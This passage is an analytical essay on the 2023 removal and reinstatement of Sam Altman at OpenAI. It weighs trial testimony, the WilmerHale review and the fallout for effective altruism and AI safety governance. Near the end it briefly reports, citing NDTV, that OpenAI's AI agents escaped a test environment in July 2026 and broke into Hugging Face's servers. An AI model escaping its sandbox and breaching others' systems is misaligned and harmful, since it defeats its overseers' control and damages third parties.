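According to Khaleej Times, Murati testified that she had feared OpenAI would fall apart, and she wanted Altman to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Financial Express quotes her as blaming the way the board handled the firing for "complete and utter chaos". She kept in close touch with Nadella and called him a "voice of reason".

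She discussed the subject again on 4 June 2026, in an interview at a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco. News outlets reported her main claim differently. According to Observer's *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup’s A.I. Model in First Interview Since OpenAI* (2026), she said OpenAI would have "imploded" without her intervention. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI would have “imploded” without Altman’s 2023 return, ex-CTO Mira Murati says* (2026) reports that she said it would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not come back.

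Both versions appear in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's own report. The opening summary is about Altman's return. The article also quotes Murati, who says she realised that the decision could be catastrophic for the company, that she had to act quickly, and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't. She was talking about her own actions, though she largely meant the effort to bring Altman back.

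Toner believes the directors' plan might have worked if Murati had defended the decision to her colleagues. That could be true if OpenAI needed Murati to hold it together, but if it needed Altman, the plan could never have worked.

By Monday night there was good reason to fear a collapse. Nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, they had somewhere to go, and competitors were recruiting them. But the executives who predicted the collapse were also making it more likely, because they had threatened to resign themselves and their names were at the top of the letter. Their prediction may still have been sincere, since people who expect a company to fail have good reason to threaten to leave it. But the state of OpenAI on Monday doesn't show what would have happened if its executives had spent the weekend asking employees to wait.

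Murati also has an interest in being remembered as the person who saved OpenAI. Some of what she said in June is less flattering to her, which makes her account more believable. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* reports her saying that, with hindsight, she would have pushed harder for more information, more transparency and a better transition plan. She avoided the interviewer's question about whether she still trusted Altman.

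Her complaint that "there wasn't any transition plan" is not quite fair, because the directors had planned for her to take over. But they had no second candidate ready when she turned against the decision.

### The terms of Altman's return

By the end of Monday, 97 percent of the staff had signed the letter, but the three independent directors were still refusing to resign. The Irish Times described a memo about "intense discussions" to unify the company. The two sides reached an agreement on Tuesday night, and the employees got most of what they had demanded.

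| What the employees demanded | What they got |
|---|---|
| All current directors resign | Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, but D'Angelo stayed |
| New lead independent directors, such as Taylor and Hurd | Taylor became chair and Summers joined him, but Hurd did not return |
| Altman gets his job back | He returned as chief executive, without a seat on the board |
| Brockman gets his job back | He returned to the company, without a seat on the board |

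Altman and Brockman gave up their seats on the board. Altman also agreed to an investigation of his conduct and accepted that D'Angelo would stay on the board, although he had repeatedly insisted that everyone who had voted to remove him should resign. D'Angelo, whom Altman had tried to get off the board in April, was now one of the three people who could dismiss him.

Over the weekend, the talks had stalled over who would sit on the new board and whether the old board would issue a statement clearing Altman of wrongdoing. Such a statement could have put the directors at legal risk, because they had just said publicly that he wasn't candid. An investigation avoided this problem because neither side had to concede that the other had been right.

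The directors could have refused all of this, since neither the employees nor Microsoft could vote them out. Even without Sutskever, any two of the three independent directors could have blocked Altman's return. By refusing, the directors would have kept legal control of OpenAI, its name and its technology, but would probably have lost the people who knew how to develop it. In exchange for giving way, they got the investigation, kept one of their own on the board and kept Altman off it for the time being.

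Altman could have refused too, because Nadella had already announced a job for him at Microsoft and most of OpenAI's employees had threatened to follow him there. He still accepted terms he had earlier rejected, which suggests that he much preferred running OpenAI to rebuilding it inside Microsoft. The employees also had a reason to accept less than they had asked for, because moving to Microsoft would have ended the share sale.

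Microsoft had no vote on the new board, but it had some influence over who might join. Nadella testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors in case Altman returned. They vetoed at least two, and one of the 14 later joined the board, according to WIRED. Nadella described Microsoft's input as suggestions, which is legally accurate, but the directors had good reason to take suggestions seriously from a company that was offering to hire their entire staff.

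The new board had three members, so D'Angelo could no longer block a decision that the other two, Taylor and Summers, supported. Altman did not rejoin the board until the following March.

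## Whether the charges against Altman held up

The deal that brought Altman back did not settle whether he had misled the board. People often merge this question with whether his conduct was bad enough to justify dismissal and whether the directors should have removed him the way they did, though the answers can differ. Sutskever, for example, never took back his criticism of Altman, but he called the process rushed and signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

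Toner gave her first detailed public account in May 2024, on the TED AI Show podcast. According to *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*, a partial transcript on the Effective Altruism Forum, she accused Altman of withholding information, misrepresenting events at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board". She admitted that he could always find an innocent-sounding explanation for any one incident, but said that after years of this the four directors no longer believed what he told them.

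*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a 2024 forum post, found most of her examples either minor or unproven. Its author generally gave Altman the benefit of the doubt, which makes the post a useful check on Toner. But it predates the trial by two years, and sworn testimony has since filled some of the gaps.

### The launch of ChatGPT

Toner's basic claim, that the board learned about ChatGPT from Twitter in November 2022, is true. By "the board" she can only mean the outside directors, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors and must have known already. Altman didn't deny the claim when an interviewer asked him about it in 2024.

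Zilis's testimony about the launch supports Toner. Zilis works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children, according to Khaleej Times, so she was hardly a neutral witness in his lawsuit. But Altman also accepts the fact that she and Toner both describe.

Altman's defence is that the ChatGPT launch seemed unimportant. He called it a low-key research release, built on GPT-3.5, a model that had been available for about eight months. The forum post quotes a report in The Atlantic that supports him. Employees who bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week guessed 100,000 at most. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't know about the launch either.

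Altman also said that he had "talked a lot" with the board about a plan for releasing models gradually. This helps him less, because if the directors were already discussing how to release models, ChatGPT was an obvious thing to mention.

The forum post argues that the omission would be serious only if the board had told Altman to report such launches, and it reports no public evidence of such a rule. That seems like the right test of misconduct. The incident shows that Altman told the outside directors little, which Toner says she already knew, but it is weak evidence that he deceived them.

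### The startup fund

OpenAI has confirmed that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. In February 2024, the company said it had put the fund in his name because that was the easiest way to get started quickly. It said the arrangement was always meant to be temporary and that Altman had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. He gave up ownership that April. The forum post points out that OpenAI made its February statement during an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, when lying would have been especially risky.

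There is no good evidence that Altman used the fund to enrich himself. But Toner complained that he hadn't told the board he owned it, and OpenAI's explanation doesn't answer that. The fund carried OpenAI's name, yet its website stated that "OpenAI itself is not an investor", as Entrepreneur noted. A director would want to know who owned it, and D'Angelo should not have had to find out because of questions at a dinner.

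Toner also said that Altman "constantly" claimed to be an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. The forum post reports a search that found no public statement going that far. The closest was his remark to the Senate in May 2023, "I have no equity in OpenAI." Toner may have been thinking of things he said in private.

Altman's "no equity" remark to the Senate was incomplete. He confirmed in court that he held an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). A senator who heard the remark would probably not have guessed this, though the omission is minor compared with the question of the fund.

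Musk's lawyers also raised Altman's other investments. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* lists Stripe, Helion and the chip company Cerebras as companies that did business with OpenAI while Altman held a stake in them. Altman testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and had stayed out of decisions where appropriate, according to The Mendocino Voice. If he meant to include the startup fund, his testimony contradicts Toner's account. He may not have counted the fund as a conflict, since he says he made no money from it.

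### Safety reviews and the Deployment Safety Board

Toner's vaguest charge in 2024 was that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors couldn't tell how well those processes were working. The forum post concluded that this could be a big deal but that nobody had provided any details.

The trial provided three examples: the test in India, the GPT-4 enhancements and GPT-4 Turbo. The charge about the India test, like the one about the launch of ChatGPT, is that Altman didn't tell the board. The charge about the enhancements is more serious, because Altman allegedly reported approvals that the safety board had not given. OpenAI presumably has written records of the safety board's approvals, so it could settle this charge more easily than any of the others.

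There is much more evidence about GPT-4 Turbo, which Altman announced at OpenAI's developer conference shortly before his removal. Murati testified that he told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "no", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. She also testified that Jason Kwon's account differed from Altman's, and that she made sure the model went through the review. Harrison Dupré doesn't name the model, but it was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo, since Sutskever's memo and McCauley's testimony contain the same story.

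Sutskever's evidence adds very little to Murati's, since he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Eddy asked him whether discussions with Altman had disturbed Kwon. Sutskever answered that he "got this information from Mira" and believed it. Three people described the incident, but only Murati is known to have had first-hand knowledge of it.

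To call this a lie, one has to establish several things, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| What has to be true | Who would know first-hand | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Altman told Murati that the legal team had cleared the model | Altman and Murati | Murati's testimony, and screenshots she supplied |
| The legal team had not cleared it | Kwon and his colleagues | Murati's account of what Kwon told her |
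| Altman knew that it had not | Altman | Only inference from the two points above |

Murati is a strong witness on the first point. She now runs a competing company, but she made the same complaint in 2023, when she still worked for Altman, and a few weeks later she was trying to get him his job back. She had no obvious reason to invent the complaint.

The third point is the weak one, because Altman could have misunderstood a lawyer, or heard "this is probably fine" and repeated it as a decision. Kwon knows what he told Altman, so he could say how likely that is. Altman has given no known answer to this charge.

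If Murati is right that the model was reviewed before release, the incident is less alarming as a safety failure than it first sounds. But the review went ahead because Murati checked with Kwon instead of taking Altman's word. The outside directors, who saw far less of the company than she did, would usually have had to take his word.

### Telling people different things

Several people who worked closely with Altman have described this behaviour from their own experience. When a lawyer asked Murati whether, by autumn 2023, she had found Altman candid with her, she answered "Not always". She also agreed that he had undermined her and had set other executives against one another.

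Bloomberg Government reports that Murati said Musk was "creating chaos" among top executives. This is probably a mistake, because Khaleej Times reports that she said this about Altman, she had used similar language about his management in 2022, and Musk left the board the year she joined OpenAI.

Sutskever's example was that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things. When Eddy asked whether Sutskever had seen this as lying, Sutskever's lawyer objected and Sutskever never answered. Altman might have lied to one of them, changed his mind, or been so vague that each man interpreted him the way he wanted to. Sutskever also had a personal reason to be angry, because Altman had reportedly reduced his role in October 2023.

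The directors' example was Altman's alleged claim that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. In 2023, The New York Times reported that McCauley had called the claim "absolutely false", while The Wall Street Journal reported more cautiously that Altman had "left a misleading perception" of another director's view. The forum post described the evidence as equivocal, partly because only Toner had made the accusation under her own name.

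McCauley has since made that statement under oath, so her opinion on Toner's seat is no longer in doubt. Exactly what Altman said is still uncertain. The best witness would be whichever director he said it to, presumably D'Angelo or Sutskever. In May 2024, Altman said publicly that he "very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection of events, but he didn't say which events.

In their April 2026 investigation for The New Yorker, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the memos by Sutskever, Dario Amodei and others as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor. The directors had already read Sutskever's memos, so those add no new support for their case. Amodei's are more valuable because he wrote them before he left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and without Murati's screenshots from 2023. He is now one of Altman's main competitors, which is a reason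 for caution about his current account, but less of one about notes he made at the time.

In her 2024 interview, Toner said that two executives had described "psychological abuse" by Altman and given the board screenshots. She almost certainly meant Sutskever and Murati, who had largely the same screenshots.

The combined testimony makes it likely that Altman often told colleagues inconsistent things, but it is weaker evidence that he knew a particular statement was false when he made it.

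### Altman's answers in court

Altman testified on 12 May 2026, a day after Sutskever. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman replied. Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, and Altman said he had heard people say that.

According to DW, Molo cited seven former OpenAI officials who had said Altman wasn't trustworthy, and asked Altman whether he had misled people in business. Altman answered that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Molo said that wasn't his question and asked again, and Altman replied, "I do not think so." Ortutay and O'Brien also reported that Altman disagreed with the testimony depicting him as dishonest.

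These answers amount to a general denial. They don't explain what Kwon told Altman about GPT-4 Turbo, or why the directors had to find out for themselves who owned the startup fund. Molo wanted the jury to distrust Altman, and a broad question about his character served that purpose at least as well as a detailed one about a safety review.

### The WilmerHale review

Altman had agreed to an investigation as part of the deal for his return. Taylor and Summers formed the committee in charge of it. On 8 December 2023 they hired Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of the law firm WilmerHale, and OpenAI announced the choice that day.

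OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings in March 2024. The firm's inquiry was far larger than any the four directors had attempted. It reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, the old board's advisers and other witnesses. It examined the management problems that people had brought to the board and others it found itself.

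WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board led to the removal. It concluded that the directors acted within their "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

"Did not mandate" means only that the board wasn't obliged to dismiss Altman. The accusations could still have been true and the dismissal right, and the finding about discretion implies that the directors were entitled to dismiss him. Most of the conduct that gets chief executives dismissed probably doesn't mandate removal either.

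WilmerHale concluded that the board's statement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". So the directors dismissed Altman because they thought he wasn't candid, and they were not hiding some other reason. But OpenAI's summary contains no finding on whether he was in fact candid, or on the startup fund, the safety reviews or what Altman said about McCauley.

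WilmerHale found that the directors had expected Altman's removal to ease management problems and hadn't foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Taylor told reporters that the directors had "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

It also found that the decision had not come from concerns about "product safety or security", how fast OpenAI was developing its models, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. McCauley's list included several safety reviews, but her complaint was that Altman had been dishonest, giving false accounts of them. The finding is consistent with this if "product safety" means a belief that some product was dangerous. But the summary gives no indication that safety reviews were involved.

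### How much weight the review can bear

OpenAI didn't publish a report by WilmerHale, though The New Yorker found in 2026 that many employees and executives had expected a written one. OODA Loop wrote in 2024 that the lawyers had "submitted their report", which suggests it was written. But the summary mentions only that WilmerHale briefed the committee several times, so the lawyers may have reported orally.

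Whether there was a written report matters because three new directors joined the board on the day OpenAI announced the result. According to The New Yorker, Altman later recalled that the new directors had been briefed orally on the details, but a person involved disputed this. The forum post assumed that at least five directors had read the report and still thought Altman should stay. If there was no written report, none of them can have read one, and the three new directors may have known little more than the public did.

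Toner and McCauley complained in The Economist in May 2024 that OpenAI had given few specifics to justify the conclusion. They had a point, though the forum post noted that people had criticised their own announcement for the same thing. It also suggested that companies don't usually publish internal investigations. That may be true, but OpenAI's directors served a charity, and their dispute was about whether its chief executive told them the truth.

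Taylor and Summers also had a stake in the outcome. They had joined the board in the deal that reinstated Altman, and an unfavourable finding could have restarted the crisis they had been brought in to end. Their committee recommended that the board endorse his rehiring. But Toner and McCauley were among the directors who had asked Taylor and Summers to serve, and Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the pair's independence. WilmerHale interviewed Sutskever, but he said he had been too removed from the process to judge the investigation itself.

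D'Angelo's position is some evidence in the review's favour. He had voted to remove Altman, and he was one of three directors on the board when the review ended four months later. Taylor announced that "we have unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. If Taylor was speaking for the whole board, D'Angelo supported Altman after hearing the results. He may have changed his mind about the charges, or decided that a second removal would do more harm than good.

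### What *Musk v. Altman* decided

The trial ended without a ruling on Altman's honesty. On 18 May 2026, the jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The nine jurors were unanimous, according to WMOT (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case.

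Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that the jurors had to decide whether Musk had sued in time before they could consider anything else. If he had, they would next have considered whether OpenAI's co-founders had misused his donations and broken their promises to him. Jurors might then have needed to decide whether they believed Altman, but they would not have been asked whether he misled Murati about a safety review or whether the board was right to fire him.

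Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The case was decided on the filing deadline, so the jury did not find that Altman was honest, and he would have won even if every charge against him were true. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman fight heads to appeal with core claims untested* makes the same point in its headline. For anyone interested in November 2023, the useful result of the case is the testimony.

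### Whether the charges justified removal

The 2016 bylaws let the directors dismiss a chief executive without cause, so they didn't need to prove their accusations as a prosecutor would. They had to decide whether they could rely on Altman in future, and by November 2023 they had good reason to doubt it. They had learned about a major product from Twitter and about the startup fund almost by accident, they believed he had misreported safety approvals, and two of his most senior colleagues had told them that he was dishonest. A board that depends on one person for its information can reasonably replace that person without first proving that he lied.

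The best argument against the removal is that the directors could have tried something less drastic first. They could have required notice before every launch, had the Deployment Safety Board report to them directly, and asked for a written list of Altman's outside interests. If he had then broken one of these rules, nobody could have called it a misunderstanding. The directors might answer that Altman was already resisting oversight and that new rules would have given him more to resist. That is plausible, but a clear refusal to follow the rules would have been much better evidence than the incidents the directors had.

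Murati knew Altman's conduct better than the outside directors did, so her wish to keep him as chief executive deserves some weight. But by then she believed the company was about to collapse, so her preference doesn't show what she would have thought of an orderly change of leadership.

For the same reason, the new board's confidence in Altman is weaker evidence than it looks. In March 2024, Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo knew that nearly all the staff had threatened to leave after Altman was removed. The four directors who removed him hadn't known this would happen when they voted. It could have been reasonable both to dismiss Altman in November, on the evidence about his honesty, and to keep him in March.

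The way the directors removed Altman is much harder to defend. WilmerHale found that they had acted on an "abridged timeframe", without telling key stakeholders in advance, conducting a full inquiry, or giving him a chance to respond.

In terms of the unilateralist's curse, the directors had to estimate both whether Altman was misleading them and whether removing him would do more good than harm. They were probably closer to the truth about whether he was misleading them. Sworn testimony gives some support to most of what they alleged, and Altman has answered little of it in detail. But they badly misjudged the effects of removing him, at least in the way they did.

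The directors' haste also weakened their case against Altman. In November 2023, they could have asked Kwon what he had told Altman about GPT-4 Turbo, while the conversation was recent and there were no lawsuits. His answer might have cleared Altman of the most specific charge in the memo, or given the directors another first-hand witness when the staff asked for evidence.

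## What the episode cost safety-minded people and organisations

The failed removal also hurt people who had no part in it. Effective altruists and AI safety researchers took much of the blame in the press, several safety-minded people lost their positions at OpenAI, and many observers stopped trusting a charity to control an AI company. The blame is well documented, but it is much harder to tell how long the damage lasted or how many of the later changes at OpenAI resulted from the removal.

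### The reaction in November 2023

Some of the first critics attacked only the directors. *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal* (Lichtenberg and Ivanova, 2023) reports that on the Friday night the investor Ron Conway called the firing an "irresponsible" board coup and compared it to Apple pushing out Steve Jobs in 1985. But by Saturday Lichtenberg and Ivanova were already describing a leading theory that the firing was part of a wider split between "accelerationists", who want AI to advance quickly, and "doomers", who fear it could destroy humanity.

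Others criticised effective altruism by name. Brian Armstrong, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if the removal was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had "torched $80B of value". ("Decel" is a mocking term for someone who wants to slow AI down.) Vinod Khosla, whose venture capital firm had invested in OpenAI, wrote in The Information that effective altruism was the directors' "religion" and that their misuse of it could have delayed benefits such as free doctors for everyone. Without naming Toner, he also mocked her job title as the kind that makes people wrongly think they understand how start-ups work.

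Journalists and commentators also often blamed effective altruism or "AI doomerism". The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, published *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI*, and The Daily Beast published *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* (2023). A week after the firing, the Wall Street Journal ran McMillan and Seetharaman's *How Effective Altruism Split Silicon Valley* (2023), whose full headline added that the movement had "fueled the blowup".

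Effective altruism was already in trouble when the board removed Altman. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's best-known supporters, had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022, and a jury had convicted him of fraud two weeks before Altman's removal. The word "another" in the title of Roberts (2023), *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, refers to this scandal. Roberts admitted that it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed to the crisis at OpenAI, but thought it was a safe bet that effective altruism would become even less popular.

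People who shared the directors' worries also expected lasting damage. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, recorded talk among investors and founders that the firing would discredit effective altruism and all concern about AI safety "forever". Zvi said they made this claim every week, but this time it was far louder and more credible. In Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, the journalist Casey Newton thought the directors were right to worry about how companies build AI but had made AI safety people look like "laughingstocks". The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Against learning from dramatic events*, later called the board affair the second biggest disaster effective altruists had faced, after FTX.

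All this shows the opinions of influential people, several of whom had money at stake, but not how many donors, recruits or political allies the movement lost. Even if somebody had counted, it would be hard to separate those losses from the ones caused by FTX's collapse, which had damaged the movement's reputation only a year before.

### Whether effective altruism deserved the blame

Reporters disagreed about how many directors had ties to effective altruism. Roberts and Newton each named two, Toner and McCauley. Other reports counted all three independent directors, and of these Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) gives the most detail. OpenAI had told a journalist in September 2023 that none of its directors were effective altruists.

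| Director | Reported ties to effective altruism |
|---|---|
| Toner | Had worked at Open Philanthropy, which also funded her centre at Georgetown; sat on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI |
| McCauley | Sat on the boards of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's main organisations, and the Centre for the Governance of AI |
| D'Angelo | Had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, and sat on the board of his software company, Asana |
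| Sutskever | None, though his views on AI were broadly sympathetic |

*Compiled from Semafor's account.*

Toner and McCauley had close ties to effective altruism. D'Angelo's ties were thin. He had worked with Moskovitz, who funds the movement, but so have plenty of people who never joined it. On this evidence, effective altruists supplied two of the four votes needed to remove Altman and depended on Sutskever and D'Angelo for the other two.

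The directors also complained about Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, as Toner confirmed in testimony that Fortune (2026) quoted. Someone with no interest in the risks of AI could object to a chief executive on those grounds.

This defence is good but incomplete. Several of McCauley's examples were about safety reviews, and a director who expects AI to become very dangerous has more reason than most to dismiss a chief executive she can't believe. The directors' worries about AI probably did make them less willing to tolerate Altman. But Armstrong's phrase "AI safety coup" suggests that they fired him to slow AI down, which is a very different claim.

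The directors made it easy to mistake the firing for a dispute about safety. Newton reported that some employees took Sutskever's defence of the firing to mean that Altman had been moving too fast, and the board published no examples to correct that impression. Lightcap and Shear both denied that the firing was about safety, but Lightcap blamed only poor communication and Shear gave no reason. Newton thought the official statements, taken together, came close to exonerating Altman.

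Semafor's reporter made a different criticism, that effective altruists lacked practical experience and were "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". She cited an early report that the board had not thought it needed advice from lawyers or communications professionals. The part about lawyers seems to be wrong, since Toner later said the directors had told their lawyers, and Sutskever complained about the quality of the legal advice. Her broader point is more persuasive, because the directors did misjudge how employees and Microsoft would react. But Sutskever and D'Angelo misjudged this too, and D'Angelo had run a company for over a decade. Even Obsolete's reply to Semafor the next day, *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, called the firing "bungled".

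The association with effective altruism outlasted the crisis. In November 2023, Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* noted that Holden Karnofsky, an executive at Open Philanthropy, had once been an OpenAI director and was married to one of Anthropic's founders. His foundation had given OpenAI at least $30 million in the company's early years. Nearly two years later, OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, was still raising the same connections when she questioned Sutskever about Toner at his deposition. Sutskever's lawyer objected that the questions were irrelevant and a waste of time, and Eddy answered that the magistrate had ruled the events of November 2023 relevant.

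Her questions show that OpenAI's lawyers still thought the connection could help discredit Toner, but not that the public still cared. By then Anthropic was also one of OpenAI's main competitors, so a family link to its founders could suggest a conflict of interest to people who had never heard of effective altruism.

### Seats, jobs and the safety team

Safety-minded people had less formal power at OpenAI after November 2023. Only the first of their losses followed directly from the removal.

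Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats as part of the deal that brought Altman back. In a New York Times column that week, reposted by Portside as *A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now*, Kevin Roose wrote, "Team Capitalism won. Team Leviathan lost." By "Leviathan" he meant the view of AI as something like an alien life form that people must restrain. He thought cautious people might still join the new board, but without the old board's power to shut the company down in an instant.

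Roose somewhat exaggerated what the cautious directors had lost. Toner and McCauley had two of the board's six votes and could not have shut anything down by themselves. But they had been able to form a majority with two colleagues, and after the deal neither had a vote. When Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, Axios' *AI's destiny* (2024) declared that Silicon Valley's billionaires now controlled AI, at the expense of the scientists who build it and the governments that have to deal with its effects.

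Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. The removal very likely contributed to his leaving, since he had voted to fire Altman and then lost his own board seat, but he did not say so. In his farewell post he expressed no grievance and wrote that he was confident the company would build safe AGI under its current leaders, including Altman. He still owned many OpenAI shares, which gave him a reason to be polite.

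Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned the same week as Sutskever and, unlike him, explained why. He wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities "for quite some time", that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". None of these complaints was about the removal. Leike had also called on the board to resign in November 2023, so he can't have lost influence for supporting the directors.

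OpenAI then broke up the superalignment team and moved its work into other research groups. It had set up the team less than a year earlier and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured at the time of the promise. The immediate reason for the breakup was that both of the team's leaders had left, but Vox also connected it to Altman's removal. Citing people who knew the team, Vox reported that month that safety staff had gradually lost trust in Altman, partly because of how he fought his dismissal.

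The removal may also have hurt the team because Sutskever had much less influence after November 2023. As a co-founder, the chief scientist and a director, he had been well placed to get computing power for it. However, the team might have ended anyway, perhaps later. Leike described a long-running disagreement, and OpenAI would have had strong commercial reasons to spend its computing power on products even if nobody had tried to fire Altman.

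The restructuring of October 2025 has the weakest connection to the removal. OpenAI said in December 2024 that it needed more capital than it had expected and that investors wanted ordinary shares. That was a sufficient reason, since investors had never liked a ceiling on their profits. They may also have been influenced by how four directors nearly destroyed the value of their stakes over a weekend, but this is a guess. The nonprofit also kept the right to appoint the company's directors, which investors would most have wanted to remove if the events of 2023 had been their main concern.

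### Trust in nonprofit control

Before the removal, OpenAI and its partners cited the board as a reason to trust the company. Altman told Bloomberg in June 2023, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." He had also said that "no one person should be trusted here", which Fortune (2023) quoted during the crisis. In early November, Microsoft's president argued that OpenAI's nonprofit status made it more trustworthy than competitors such as Meta, according to Semafor.

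After Altman's return, it was much harder to argue that OpenAI's nonprofit board could control the company. "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad", said Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, in WIRED's *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of the AI industry, thought it a bad sign that a board could be so easily overpowered, whatever its reasons for firing Altman. Scientific American's opinion article *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* went furthest, describing a conspiracy of very rich people who had "defanged" the nonprofit because they disliked its decision.

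Jaan Tallinn's reaction is more telling because he had funded this kind of arrangement. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had put millions into AI start-ups and nonprofits linked to effective altruism. He told Semafor that the crisis "highlights the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them. He also noted that bettors on a prediction market now expected the affair to turn out badly for efforts to reduce AI risk. He said he was still confused about what had happened, so this was a first impression.

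A commenter on Mowshowitz's timeline explained why the problem might go beyond OpenAI. If a nonprofit AI company succeeds and then slows down for safety's sake, a much larger company can offer to hire all its staff. If they accept, the nonprofit's directors keep their legal powers but have no staff left to direct. Microsoft had just made OpenAI's staff such an offer, and another large company could do the same at any AI developer whose staff didn't want to slow down.

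David Shrier, a professor at Imperial College Business School, saw "a colossal failure of governance", which he blamed partly on OpenAI's rapid growth. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in about six weeks, which he said was "barely enough time to schedule a board meeting". He thought OpenAI had outgrown a board that might have coped with a smaller company, and that a better-equipped board could have done more.

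People who preferred laws to company boards were less disappointed. Brando Benifei, who was leading the European Parliament's negotiations on the EU's AI Act, said the events showed "we need to have regulation". Rumman Chowdhury, who used to run Twitter's ethical AI team, said that "in a way" she was glad it had happened, because it showed that companies which mix profit with a charitable purpose would not work. Even Ord thought that if the board had always been powerless, exposing this was "probably a good thing".

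During the week of OpenAI's crisis, France, Germany and Italy were arguing that the AI Act should let the makers of large general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The crisis gave Benifei's side an example to use against that proposal. The deal that negotiators reached in December 2023 imposed legal duties on the model makers, though many other things were also pushing negotiators in that direction.

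The loss of trust therefore hurt safety-minded people who had put their money or hopes into voluntary arrangements such as OpenAI's, but it gave an argument to those who had always wanted government intervention.

Altman was still defending the arrangement at the trial in 2026, where he called it "wonderful" that OpenAI had created one of the largest nonprofits in the world, with a "role to protect the technology", according to California Insider. He was answering Musk's accusation that he had stolen a charity, so he had a strong reason to praise it. Ord's objection was about whether the nonprofit's directors could overrule the chief executive, and the size of its holding doesn't settle that.

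### Evidence against lasting damage

The prediction that nobody would take AI safety seriously again was wrong. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI endorsed. In September, Altman joined Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in calling for a slowdown, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. In 2023, Armstrong had used "decel" as an insult for people who wanted a slowdown.

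Not everyone in the industry agreed. According to NDTV, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted to press ahead. But the argument was now between the heads of the largest companies, and favouring a slowdown no longer marked someone as an outsider.

The change probably happened because AI systems had become far more capable and some had caused real harm, with little of it due to people forgetting November 2023. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. NDTV credits this incident with starting the debate about slowing down. People can take AI risks seriously because of such harm and still think badly of effective altruism, so renewed concern about AI safety doesn't show that the movement has recovered. Safety advocates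 might also have got a hearing sooner if the removal had gone differently.

OpenAI also rebuilt some of its safety oversight. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who studies the safety of AI models, joined the board in August 2024. He later became chair of its Safety and Security Committee, which can delay the release of a model. This power is narrower than dismissing the chief executive, but the committee can use it without risking the whole company. The committee also addresses some of McCauley's complaints, because its directors review safety decisions directly and depend less on what Altman tells them.

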